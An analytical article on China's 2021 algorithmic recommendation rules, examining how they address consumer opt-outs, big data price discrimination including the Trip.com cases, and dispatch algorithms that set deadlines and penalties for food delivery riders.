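# Price discrimination, opt-outs and delivery work under China's 2021 algorithm rules

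## What the provisions require and how they are enforced

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions ("the provisions") are Chinese government rules for the software that online platforms use to choose what people see, rank search results or assign work. Four agencies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. One of them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is the internet regulator and coordinates enforcement. The others are the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition, pricing and consumer law.

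Three of the articles protect people against platforms by letting users opt out of personalised recommendations, requiring care for workers whom an algorithm dispatches, and forbidding unreasonable price discrimination. Other articles require platforms to promote "mainstream" values and forbid them from manipulating online opinion. How much effect the protective articles could have depends on their wording, the penalties for breaking them and whether anyone checks compliance.

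### Origin of the rules

Part of the impetus for the rules came from food delivery. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost 98 percent of a market with about six million riders, and their software assigned orders and set the time allowed for each delivery. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of the riders' conditions. According to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du 2022), it found time limits so tight that riders ran red lights to escape fines, and recommended routes that led against traffic or through walls. Within a month the article had more than three million views on the social network Weibo. The platforms reacted the day after publication, well before any rule on algorithms existed. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers offer to wait five minutes longer.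 Publicity alone had thus already changed the platforms' practices a little, which any assessment of the law's effects has to take into account.

The political moment helped, because from late 2020 the government acted against China's largest technology companies. It cancelled the stock-market listing of Ant Financial, an affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba, and fined Meituan $530 million in an antitrust case. It later fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.28 billion after a year-long investigation. Sheehan and Du doubt that officials had ordered the Renwu article, but it criticised an industry they were already targeting. The new tolerance for criticism did not extend to the riders, and police detained those who tried to organise strikes.

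In July 2021 SAMR, the CAC and five other bodies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set and assess deliveries, and to use a "moderate" one. The CAC released its draft of the provisions on 27 August, with comments due a month later, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). On 17 September the CAC and eight other agencies issued a guiding opinion that aimed to create a comprehensive system of algorithm governance within about three years. A Chinese legal commentary, which the Washington research institute CSIS published in translation, quotes the CAC's reasons for the final text. The CAC presented discrimination, addiction and "big data swindling" (overcharging loyal customers on the basis of data about them) as a threat to ideological security as well as to fairness and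 users' rights.

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an annotated translation from a Stanford University project, lists the changes between the draft and the final text. Three agencies joined the CAC, and new articles covered online news, older users and monopolistic conduct. Article 10 lost its ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" and now forbids only tags built on illegal or harmful keywords. The commentary in CSIS's translation welcomed the deletion, arguing that the terms were too vague to apply. That may be so, but the article on price discrimination kept the word "unreasonable", which is hardly more precise.

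### What the clauses demand

The provisions define recommendation broadly. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, search and filter it, or "dispatch and decide". The last type extends the provisions to riders and drivers. Article 2 has no separate type for algorithms that set prices, although Article 21 deals with prices.

Article 17 requires providers to let users opt out, by offering either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off. The provider chooses which to offer, and the word "convenient" applies only to the switch. Once a user turns recommendations off, the provider must stop them immediately. It must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them, and must give an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests.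 The article does not require a platform to stop collecting the data behind the recommendations. Article 16 also requires providers to tell users that an algorithm is in use and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms.

Article 20 requires providers that dispatch work to protect workers' lawful rights, including pay, rest and leave. They must also "establish and perfect" their algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay, setting working time, and rewarding and penalising workers. The article contains no figures, such as a minimum delivery time, a maximum working day or a pay floor. Sheehan and Du call the draft's language vague, and the final wording is not much better, because a platform that revises its dispatch algorithm every month can claim to be perfecting it.

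Article 21 bars platforms that sell goods or services from using algorithms to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms on consumers because of their preferences, trading habits or similar characteristics. The provisions do not define "unreasonable", and a platform is likely to argue that a given difference has a commercial reason.

The public-opinion clauses are wordier and in places more exact. Article 6 requires providers to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", and forbids them to use recommendations to harm national security or disturb social order. Article 11 requires content in line with mainstream values to appear prominently on front pages and in trending searches, selected topics, ranked lists and pop-up windows. Under Article 13, an online news service needs a licence, may not fabricate news, and may carry news only from a range of sources set by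 the state. Article 14 prohibits fake accounts and fake likes. Although Article 11 requires platforms to promote some content, Article 14 also bars them from hiding information, rigging lists or controlling trending searches to influence online opinion or evade supervision.

### Penalties

Two articles near the end of the provisions settle what a breach costs. The clauses divide between them as follows.

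| Penalty article | Protective clauses | Public-opinion clauses | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | 16 (notice to users), 17 (opt-outs) | 14 (manipulation of lists and opinion) | A warning or public criticism and an order to correct. After a refusal, or in grave cases, suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Other laws and administrative regulations take precedence where they cover the breach |
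| Article 32 | 20 (workers), 21 (price discrimination) | 6 (mainstream values), 11 (front pages and trending lists), 13 (news) | Whatever other laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules prescribe |

The provisions set direct fines for breaching some of the rules on content and some of the rules that protect people. A platform that withholds the opt-out faces the same direct fine as one that rigs a trending list, while the articles on delivery riders and mainstream values both depend on other law.

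Referral to other law can lead to a heavier penalty than the provisions' own fine. In 2021 the maximum fine under the provisions, 100,000 yuan, was worth about $15,500, and the antitrust fine on Meituan was more than thirty thousand times as large. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) ranks the provisions below national laws and the regulations of the State Council, the central government. This ranking affects the opt-out because, according to the commentary that CSIS translated, the E-Commerce Law and the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021 already required companies to offer an option without personal targeting when they push information or market goods by algorithm. The fine in Article 31 applies only where those laws do not supply the penalty.

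However, the effect of a referral depends on the law it refers to. Several rules already covered price discrimination. The tourism ministry had banned discriminatory pricing algorithms in online travel in August 2020, and antitrust guidelines of February 2021 dealt with dominant platforms that treat customers differently based on their data. Article 20 probably has less existing law to support it. Sheehan and Du describe the riders as typically rural migrants without insurance or proper legal protection, so a referral to existing law probably does little for them.

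### Filing and security assessment

The focus on public opinion is much clearer in the rules on supervision. Article 24 creates a register of algorithms at the CAC. A provider required to file has ten working days from the start of its service to submit its name, the algorithm's type and field of application, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. It also has ten working days to report any later changes. If the documents are complete, the authorities issue a filing number within thirty working days, which the provider must display on its website or app. Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment.

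That group consists of services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". Harm to a consumer or a worker triggers neither duty. On the text alone, a shop that overcharged its loyal customers would not have to file anything unless it could also sway public opinion or mobilise people. Article 23 softens this somewhat by requiring regulators to grade providers by other criteria as well, including the number of users and how much an algorithm interferes with their behaviour. Article 28 also allows the agencies to assess any recommendation service, including those that don't have to file, and to set a deadline for corrections.

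The CAC's first published list of filed algorithms, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), included delivery platforms. Of its thirty entries, seventeen are personalised recommendation algorithms and three belong to the dispatch class. Meituan filed the system that estimates when an order will arrive and matches the order to a rider. The entry for Fengniao, Ele.me's delivery arm, describes software that assigns orders to riders who have time to spare and are heading the right way. Cainiao, a logistics company, filed a tool that predicts when parcels will arrive. The list includes no ride-hailing algorithms, and none of the descriptions mentions setting a price.

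According to Sheehan and Du, delivery systems had to file because the provisions include dispatch algorithms. That explains why the register has a class for them, but Article 24 also requires influence on opinion or a capacity to mobilise people, and it is not obvious how software that matches riders to orders meets that test. Pi and colleagues point out that the rules do not define the trigger for filing. Perhaps the regulator wanted the most criticised algorithms in the country to be registered, and the vague wording allowed it.

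The public versions of filings disclose limited information. Meituan's states that its algorithm shows the longest of four estimated delivery times, and Ele.me's states that it will not adopt the minimum time. These are the companies' descriptions of their own products. *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022) reported that the published material contained no computer code. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told McGregor that the extent of the CAC's own access to code was "a big question mark". The regulator receives more than it publishes, including a self-assessment that companies complete on a template for their type of algorithm. One of these templates covers dispatch algorithms. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify the self-assessments and doubt that the authorities have the capacity to verify them fully.

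The same study describes the register as a form of approval before market entry. That description fits generative AI, where local CAC offices consult with companies and test their models, better than it fits a delivery app in 2022. Article 24 lets a provider file after launch, and Article 25 makes complete documents the only condition for receiving a filing number. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms, nearly nine in ten of them generative AI, and it had become a rather marginal tool for monitoring prices or working conditions.

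### The 2024–25 campaign and the 2026 negative list

The three-year period set by the guiding opinion ended in September 2024. In November, the four agencies behind the provisions began a campaign against "typical issues" of platform algorithms, as part of the CAC's "Qinglang" (clear and bright) series of clean-up drives. It targeted repetitive feeds that enclose users in "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, harm to delivery workers, price discrimination against loyal customers, and poor service for minors and the elderly. The provisions had addressed nearly all of these problems almost three years earlier, so the agencies evidently did not consider them solved.

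The campaign's demands were more concrete than the articles. According to the technology news site TechNode, delivery platforms had to disclose their rules for estimating times, calculating fees and planning routes, and had to provide a clear channel for appeals. Platforms could not vary the price of the same product by a user's age, occupation or level of spending. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, companies had until 31 December 2024 to examine and correct themselves, verification of their findings took up January, and an assessment of the effects was due by 14 February 2025. Users could send reports to a dedicated address throughout. In early January, MLex's *Chinese local authorities, major platforms respond to algorithm governance campaign* (2025) found local authorities and platforms actively taking part, but that does not show whether the campaign was effective. The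 six weeks for verification and assessment were a short time to test how large platforms' software behaves, rather than just read the companies' accounts of it.

Bodies that had no part in issuing the provisions continued the work on riders and drivers. *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益* (沈, 2026) reports a State Council Information Office press conference in September 2026, where a spokesman for the Communist Party's Central Social Work Department said that the department and its partners had worked on the algorithms of eight key platforms in 2025 and extended this to 25 key and local platforms in 2026. He said that unreasonable dispatch and opaque pay rules had improved. He gave no measurement of the improvement, but offered the example that in some places the delivery clock now stops while a rider waits at a red light. *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (陆 and 陈, 2026) reports that the official trade unions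 also negotiated, and that eighteen platforms had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms by 10 November 2026.

In January 2026, the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that lifestyle service platforms should avoid. It applies to food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, online travel and ticketing. The CAC held a meeting on the list on 3 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026). MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports that nineteen platforms sent representatives. The regulator published its first results on 8 May. TechNode reported that fourteen platforms had introduced 63 measures and made 139 commitments. It also reported thirteen new measures at Meituan, covering the transparency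 of its recommendation and dispatch systems, the protection of riders and the rules for allocating orders.

Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) describes the pledges. Several platforms promised not to assign orders based on a worker's gender, age or past order-taking. Delivery windows became more flexible, and fines for lateness largely ended. The platforms also promised not to charge customers different prices for the same product based on their browsing history, purchasing power or willingness to pay. This promise applies only "under identical transaction conditions", a phrase that is open to dispute, much like "unreasonable" in Article 21.

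The platforms did most of the checking themselves. Local cyberspace regulators, with other departments, ordered them to inspect and correct their algorithms, and the CAC then announced the totals. MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) calls the exercise an initial round of self-inspection. The totals cover what companies did or promised, so a rewritten help page could count as much as ending a fine. The CAC complained of "selective rectification" and of platforms that would not act until their competitors had. It plans special inspections only "when necessary", and it threatens penalties for serious violations under existing laws and regulations, much as Article 32 already did.

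## Price discrimination

Big data price discrimination means using data about customers to charge them different prices for the same thing. The Chinese term, *dashuju shashu*, refers more narrowly to overcharging regular customers. Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, explains that regular customers are the usual target because a platform needs a customer's history to estimate the highest price they will accept, and it has little history for new users. Article 21 of the provisions forbids such price differences where they are "unreasonable", but this standard is hard to apply because several lawful practices can result in the same price for a customer as unlawful discrimination.

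### A worked example

Suppose a hotel room has a standard rate of 500 yuan. Lin books through a travel app every month, and Chen opened an account on the same app today. Lin can get a worse deal than Chen in four ways.

| Practice | What happens | Does Article 21 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge for a loyal user | At the same moment, Chen sees 500 yuan and Lin sees 560, because the app predicts that Lin will not shop around | Yes |
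| Price that moves with stock | Everyone sees 500 yuan while ten rooms are free, and 560 once only two are left. Lin looks later than Chen | No |
| New-customer coupon | Both see 500 yuan. Every new account gets 60 yuan off its first booking, so Chen pays 440 | Probably not |
| Personalised ranking | Both would pay 500 yuan for the room, but Lin's results open with rooms at 700 yuan and bury this one on the third page | Doubtful |

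The surcharge falls under Article 21 because it depends on Lin's trading habits. The price that changes with the number of free rooms does not, because it is the same for anyone who looks at that moment.

The coupon is based on the customer's history, so its legality depends on whether the difference is reasonable. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation addressed this in trial guidance in November 2021, a few weeks before the provisions came out. It accepts offers to new users for a reasonable period, random offers under fair rules, and special treatment that protects vulnerable groups. It also tells platforms not to base terms on how often customers browse or buy, their willingness or ability to pay, their dependence on the platform, or the brand of their phone. The guidance is local and does not interpret Article 21, but it is much clearer on this question than the provisions.

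Article 21 is harder to apply to ranking. Lin can still book the room for 500 yuan if she scrolls far enough, so its price has not changed. A lawyer might argue that hiding the room worsens her "trading conditions", since the Shanghai guidance counts trading opportunities among them, but the opt-out in Article 17 is the more obvious remedy. In Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026), Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, says that platforms mostly discriminate by recommending products that match a user's price tolerance, and seldom by changing prices directly. If she is right, Article 21 is weakest against the most common form of price discrimination.

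### What a customer has to prove

Lin sees 560 yuan on her phone whether that is the surcharge or the stock price. A screenshot from Chen showing 500 yuan proves that the prices differed, but not why. According to 听风译码 (2026), in *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价*, the ordinary rule on evidence requires the consumer to show that the platform set the price from a user profile, that it had no legitimate reason, and that she suffered a loss. Most of the evidence on the first two points is in the pricing algorithm, which is the platform's trade secret.

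Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu write in *From Consumer Rights to Personal Information Protection* (2024) that consumers very rarely win price discrimination cases. In a Changsha case they describe, over food delivery fees, the platform showed that its fees changed with the time of day. The court held that prices at different times were not comparable and that there was insufficient evidence of data-based pricing. Wen and Zhu rightly find this unconvincing, because a fee can change with demand and still include a surcharge for regular customers. They think the platform should have had to explain why the fee changed.

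Proving the loss is difficult too. Chen's 500 yuan may not be the fair price, because the app may have overcharged Chen too, by a smaller amount. Most overcharges are a few yuan, so suing costs far more than the customer could recover.

Small sums also make it harder to decide what counts as "unreasonable". Some scholars reserve the word for very large price differences. Wen and Zhu object that the ban would then cover almost nothing, and they would judge a difference by its reason instead of its size. They propose that a consumer should only have to prove that the prices differed and that the platform had already collected her data. The platform would then have to justify the price. The Personal Information Protection Law already presumes that a company is at fault when it harms someone's rights in their data. However, fault is the easier part of these cases, and the presumption does not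 establish that a price was discriminatory.

### Ms Hu against Trip.com

The best-known consumer victory came before the provisions existed. In July 2020 a Ms Hu paid nearly 2,900 yuan for a lake-view room at a Hilton hotel through the travel company Trip.com, also known as Ctrip. At checkout she found that the listed price was just under 1,400 yuan, although she was a long-standing customer with a high membership tier. In 2021 a court in Zhejiang province ordered Trip.com to refund the difference and pay her nearly 4,800 yuan in total on the ground of fraud, for which consumers can claim triple damages. Three times the difference of about 1,500 yuan is 4,500 yuan, so damages probably made up most of the award.

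Commentators disagree on how far the courts addressed price discrimination. While the case was under appeal, Han Kun Law Offices (2021) wrote in *应对多层次的“大数据杀熟”规制体系* that the first court had found fraud in the company's improper collection and use of data. Sixth Tone notes that people often cite the ruling as the first judicial recognition of price discrimination in China, but 听风译码 says the court avoided ruling on price discrimination itself. Wen and Zhu cite the appeal judgment for a simpler test, that a price "far above the market price" amounts to fraud.

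Hu's evidence fits the simpler test better. She compared her bill with the hotel's listed price, not with another customer's bill, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a new user would also have paid 2,900 yuan. Her case shows that a customer can win a case over a very large overcharge when an invoice happens to reveal it. It would be little help to Lin, because an extra 60 yuan hardly puts a price far above the market.

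### Overlapping laws

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also bans "unreasonable" differences in price. It adds a duty to keep automated decisions transparent and their results fair. Han Kun points out that companies must assess the impact on personal information before they automate such decisions. As part of a national law, the article carries more weight than Article 21, but it does not define "unreasonable" either.

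Later rules use a different test. A State Council regulation of 2024 forbids businesses from charging different prices for the same product without the consumer's knowledge when trading conditions are equal. The Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Online Trading Platform Rules, in force since 1 February 2026, apply that test to the rules that platforms write for their users. The measures mainly add to enforcement. They name the article of the Consumer Protection Law that sets the penalty, whereas Article 32 of the provisions refers only to other law in general. Platforms must also give inspectors data and technical help, and market regulators must publish the penalties they impose.

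The pricing rules that took effect on 10 April 2026 contain the fullest definition. According to Allen & Gledhill's *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), platforms and their merchants may not, without adequate transparency, use data, algorithms or platform rules to charge consumers different prices under equivalent conditions based on their willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits. If consumers pay different prices, the seller must prominently display the rules for those prices. It must also explain prices that change over time and show any surcharge separately from a fixed base price. In the standard example, Lin could see a base price of 500 yuan, a surcharge of 60 yuan and the reason for the surcharge.

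These rules seem to have attracted more attention than Article 21 ever did. A report on the news site Huanqiu called them the first departmental rule to ban big data price discrimination explicitly, although Article 21 was four years older. They are also lenient, because a minor breach carries no penalty if it causes no harm and the company corrects it promptly. A platform that refunds Lin's 60 yuan when she complains might well avoid a penalty.

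Wang concludes that personalised pricing without the consumer's knowledge is now illegal whatever the company's market share. A company could try to meet this knowledge test by telling customers about the practice in terms too vague to mean much. In Cheng's *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules*, Cui Lili, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, warns that platforms could satisfy the disclosure rules without revealing what materially affects their prices. Articles 21 and 24 should still forbid an unreasonable price difference that the customer knows about, which is perhaps the best reason to keep the older wording.

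So far the authorities have relied heavily on meetings and promises. Just before the pricing rules took effect, three agencies held a guidance meeting and told some platforms to correct pricing problems, according to CCPIT's *China prepares for new online platform price rules* (2026). An industry association then published a self-discipline initiative, summarised in GMT8 Press' *The China Internet Association has issued the "Internet Platform Price Behavior Self-discipline* (2026). JD.com, Meituan and others had already pledged in April 2021 not to use data to overcharge regular customers. In January 2026 Dewu and Pinduoduo announced measures against price discrimination after Shanghai's internet regulator called in more than twenty platforms. The promises under the negative list followed within months, which suggests that the earlier pledges had not solved the problem.

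### The 2026 decision against Trip.com

On 25 July 2026 SAMR ordered Trip.com to pay 5.179 billion yuan, or about $760 million. This was a fine of 3.52 billion yuan, or 7.5 percent of the company's 2025 sales in China, plus 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains. Trip.com also had to return about 122 million yuan in deposits to hotels. It accepted the decision the same day, according to TechNode's *Ctrip hit with $760 million antitrust fine over market dominance abuse* (2026).

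The decision has two counts, both concerning hotels, according to 付's account of SAMR's announcement in *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (2026). Trip.com made its top tier of hotels deal with it exclusively, and it forced other hotels to give it the lowest price anywhere online. 新京报's *反垄断亮剑！携程被罚没51亿余元，首破“全网最低价”潜规则* (2026) describes how this worked. The contracts did not mention exclusivity, but account managers told hotels they would lose their status if they appeared on rival platforms. Hotels in the second tier had to undercut their own prices elsewhere by 20 yuan or at least 5 percent. Software monitored competing sites and lowered the hotels' prices, in one case from 480 yuan to 130 for a holiday night.

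Trip.com's arrangements were almost the reverse of charging a loyal customer more, and the company argued that they benefited consumers. SAMR answered that short-term prices are not the only measure of consumer welfare, and found that the arrangements distorted competition and ultimately harmed consumers.

Some commentary nevertheless links the penalty to price discrimination. A summary on the website Huxiu, attached to an article by 听风译码, lists price discrimination among the causes of the fine, but 听风译码 wrote in the article that the penalty dealt with monopoly and left the overcharging of regular customers unsolved. Wang wrote that the investigation mainly concerned Trip.com's interference with hotel prices but also touched on big data price discrimination, though the decision includes no such count.

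SAMR could have alleged price discrimination, because the article of the Anti-Monopoly Law that it applied also forbids a dominant company to treat equal trading partners differently without good reason. In 2021 Han Kun had considered this route difficult, partly because a regulator must first define the market and prove dominance. SAMR did both in this case. According to Slaughter and May's *A costly trip*, it also analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data and examined algorithmic code. The complaints behind the case came from hotels, industry groups and competitors, which may explain its focus. Or SAMR may have looked for discrimination between consumers and not found enough evidence. Either way, a regulator that opens a formal case can overcome the secrecy that defeats a consumer in court.

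Three days later the Shanghai consumer council published four demands for Trip.com. The company should rebuild its pricing algorithm so that spending power, travel needs, membership level and type of device no longer raise the price. It should stop forcing add-ons on customers and make its charges transparent. When it confirms an unreasonable price difference, it should pay three times that difference within 24 hours. It should also regularly check for large gaps between its prices for foreign hotels and front-desk prices. The council accepted prices that change with the supply of rooms, which is the same distinction as in the example above.

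The company had addressed the subject only on the day of the fine, when its nineteen corrective measures included a one-sentence promise to practise "algorithms for good" and guard firmly against big data price discrimination. 听风译码 observes that the company offered no plan for an algorithm audit, no outside supervision and no way for customers to compare prices. The article appeared two days after the council's demands and mentions no further reply. The demand for compensation would have helped customers most, but the council did not say who, apart from the company, would check the complaints.

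### Penalties for treating consumers differently

Discussions of the law contain no example of a penalty based on Article 21. Wang quotes the article in a detailed review of personalised pricing and describes enforcement in Europe and investigations in the United States, but names no Chinese penalty for charging consumers personalised prices, and neither do the analyses of the Trip.com decision. This suggests that Article 21 has produced no landmark case, though a local office may have imposed a fine that drew little notice.

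Neither weak penalties nor a lack of tools fully explains this. Shenzhen's data regulation, in force since January 2022, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan for serious cases of big data price discrimination. In February 2021, Zhejiang province launched an automated system that monitors platforms for five practices, including such price discrimination. Han Kun saw such steps as a sign that regulators were ready to act.

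### Surveys and price tests

Many Chinese consumers think platforms overcharge them. In a Beijing Consumers Association questionnaire reported in 2022, more than 80 percent of respondents believed they had experienced big data price discrimination. Researchers at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that more than 60 percent of users of online travel platforms suspected it. In an online survey by the newspaper group Nandu in late 2020, personalised pricing was the practice respondents resented most.

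All these figures measure customers' beliefs or annoyance. A customer who sees a fare rise between two searches may think the seller raised it because of her profile, when in fact the cheaper seats have sold out. Customers can just as easily miss a real surcharge if they never see the prices shown to others.

The UK's competition authority did measure prices, and found much less. It reported in 2018 that 6 percent of the prices it examined differed, by less than 1.6 percent on average. On Lin's room, a difference of that size would be under 8 yuan. Wang stresses that the study covered few markets and considered only one of the many customer characteristics a seller might use. It is also not direct evidence about Chinese platforms in 2026.

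The Chinese evidence on actual prices is mostly single comparisons. Li Dexiang, a delegate to the National People's Congress, said in 2026 that he and his wife had seen different prices on two phones for the same flight and cabin at the same time. 听风译码 cites press reports that Didi charged iPhone users 20 percent more than Android users, and that the online supermarket Tmall quoted a premium member 74.63 yuan for a product that cost an ordinary user 62.80 yuan. It also describes a traveller who found a room in Japan for 7,000 yuan on Trip.com and 4,000 yuan at the front desk. That comparison is between two sellers, so, like Hu's invoice, it cannot show how the platform treats different users.

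Sellers have a profit motive for price discrimination. A study of Netflix by the economist Benjamin Shiller estimated that prices based on browsing history could raise profits by 14.55 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for prices based on demographic data. That estimate does not measure how often companies set prices this way. A proper test would repeatedly compare the prices shown to accounts with different histories for the same room at the same moment. It would also compare pairs of accounts with identical histories to measure how much prices vary by chance.

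### Coupons

Guo expects open price differences to mostly disappear, because customers can document them with screenshots. She predicts that platforms will discriminate through coupons instead. The app could show Lin and Chen the same price of 500 yuan, then give Chen a 70-yuan coupon and Lin a 10-yuan one. Chen would pay 430 yuan and Lin 490, the same 60-yuan gap as with the original surcharge.

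This is one insider's opinion, but part of what it describes had already happened. In 2024 Wen and Zhu described platforms that kept regular customers out of promotions and discounted purchases. During the 2025 Singles' Day sales, Taobao and Pinduoduo used AI-driven coupons that changed prices in real time, according to Cheng. Such coupons don't necessarily discriminate against loyal customers, but they make it very hard for two shoppers to compare what they paid.

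The law also covers coupons. Article 21 applies to "other terms" as well as prices, and the 2026 pricing rules count subsidies as pricing conduct. A platform must state who qualifies for a subsidy, how it works, and when and on what conditions it applies. Offering every new account a larger coupon would probably be legal if the platform announced it, but giving Lin a smaller one because the software predicts she will book anyway should not be, at least if the platform keeps that reason from her.

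Proof is again difficult, and more so than with an open surcharge. Different coupons in two screenshots could result from a lawful welcome offer, a random draw or a judgement about Lin's willingness to pay. Lin could not check which it was, but an inspector could, because the pricing rules require platforms to preserve pricing and transaction data and to cooperate with SAMR.

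## Delivery workers and dispatch algorithms

For every order, a dispatch algorithm chooses which rider carries it, how long the trip may take and what it pays. About seven in ten of Meituan's active riders are "crowdsourced", which means they register through an app and log on when they like. Contractors recruit and manage the others, known as dedicated riders, according to *外卖大战“停火”，今夏无“爆单”* (郑, 2026).

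### How the deadline presses riders

The software estimates how long an order should take and turns the estimate into a deadline. A rider who misses it loses money or points. The app also records the actual delivery time, which can shorten the estimate for the next rider. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) explains that the clock starts when the customer places the order, so a slow kitchen uses up the rider's time.

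The deadline for a trip can shrink if the app sets it at the average of recent delivery times. In a simplified example, half the riders take 36 minutes and half take 44, so the deadline is 40. The slower riders now face a fine, so they run red lights to arrive in 40 minutes. The average falls to 38 minutes, and so does the deadline. If the slower riders keep speeding up to meet each new deadline, it falls to 37 minutes, then 36.5, and approaches 36, although the road has not changed. It can fall further if the faster riders hurry too.

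Meituan's app shows customers the longest of four estimates, according to its public filing. This would slow the decline in estimated delivery times but not stop it if all four estimates draw on past deliveries. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports that the average delivery in 2019 took ten minutes less than three years earlier. Better routes may account for some of that drop.

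Paying riders by the order adds to the pressure, because a faster rider can deliver more orders whatever the deadline is. Riders can also benefit from working long hours. In *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026), a team leader in Chongqing told Workers' Daily that hard-working riders get priority for good orders, so many of them start early and finish late to keep their advantage.

### Article 20 and the 2021 guidance

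Article 20 sets a general duty to protect workers' pay and rest, but it does not settle whether a platform may fine a rider for lateness or who bears the cost when a restaurant is slow. It also does not require platforms to consult riders. Articles 17 and 22 provide for explanations and complaint channels for "users", but in DigiChina's translation neither article makes clear whether riders count as users.

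SAMR's July 2021 guidance came out five months earlier but was more specific. According to Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021), riders should earn at least the local minimum wage, and platforms should relax delivery times "appropriately". The guidance ruled out the "strictest algorithm", which in the example above would set the target at the fastest riders' 36 minutes. A moderate algorithm would set it closer to 40. However, a moderate target also shrinks if the platform keeps recalculating it from rushed deliveries.

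In guidance issued the same year, the labour ministry told companies to sign contracts even with workers who lack a full legal "labor relationship", and to provide insurance or help workers obtain it (Popov, 2022). It also emphasised the role of unions. The guidance carried limited weight in court because it was a departmental document, not a statute. In 2023 the ministry added guides on rest, pay and the publication of work rules. In a notice, Guangdong's labour department (2023) told local offices to press companies to improve the algorithm rules that affect workers' rights.

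### Meituan's fines for late deliveries

Meituan took about four years to replace its late-delivery fines. According to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026), the company began in 2022 with a trial among dedicated riders that replaced the fines with a star rating rewarding good service. The trial did not include crowdsourced riders, who were already the majority.

In December 2024 Meituan started a trial for crowdsourced riders in Quanzhou, Fujian province. Riders lost points instead of money for late deliveries and earned points for punctual ones. Early in 2025 the company began testing a points card modelled on the penalty points of a driving licence. On 26 August 2025 it announced that it would end all fines for lateness by the end of the year, and by November 2026 the card was in use nationwide.

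Under the card system, an occasional late delivery no longer costs a rider money, which helps riders delayed by slow kitchens. But a rider who is often late and falls below the required score must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. One Beijing rider told 郑 that he now earns 200 to 300 yuan a day, so a one-day suspension would cost him that much. According to 陆 and 陈, Meituan also gives new riders exemption cards and help with dispatch.

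Taobao Flash Sale, the successor to Ele.me, uses a similar system. Its crowdsourced riders start with 70 points, lose up to two for a late delivery and receive an extra reward if they have more than 75. If that reward is money, a rider with 76 points can lose income through one late delivery, although the platform says lateness no longer affects income. JD.com's delivery service was still phasing out its deductions in May 2026.

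Riders can also lose orders for unsafe riding. 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply from Shanghai's market regulator to local legislators, describes a safety score at Meituan that reflects traffic violations and accidents. Riders with low scores get fewer orders or compulsory training. A rider who runs a red light to protect another score may therefore lower his safety score, but probably only if he is caught.

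### Stopping the clock

The newest change began in late July 2026, when delivery apps in parts of Suzhou started recording the time riders spend waiting at red lights and adding it to the deadline. A Suzhou rider told Xinhua that riders no longer needed to run red lights. On 13 August Meituan, Taobao and JD.com promised to introduce the system in Beijing. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes the Beijing plan as a future trial in parts of the city.

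Whatever the deadline, a rider who jumps a red light finishes sooner and can take another order. Longer deadlines in bad weather don't remove that incentive. A rider in Tianjin said that orders with a 30-minute deadline got about 50 minutes in heavy rain, but his hours and number of orders stayed much the same.

### Algorithm negotiation

The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, began negotiating rules on algorithms and labour with platforms before a national procedure existed. *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining* describes an April 2025 agreement with Ele.me in Shanghai as the country's first on algorithms and labour rules. In March 2026, the federation, the labour ministry and two business associations issued trial guidelines for such negotiations.

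法治日报's *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026) lists the five core topics:

- how the platform allocates orders
- income and commission
- working hours and rest
- time estimates and routes
- assessment, rewards and penalties

The workers' side must have at least five representatives. The platform's union chooses them, with guidance from local or industry unions, from workers who nominate themselves or whom union branches recommend. The union considers their moral character, job, experience, sex and region, and gives preference to long-serving, active workers.

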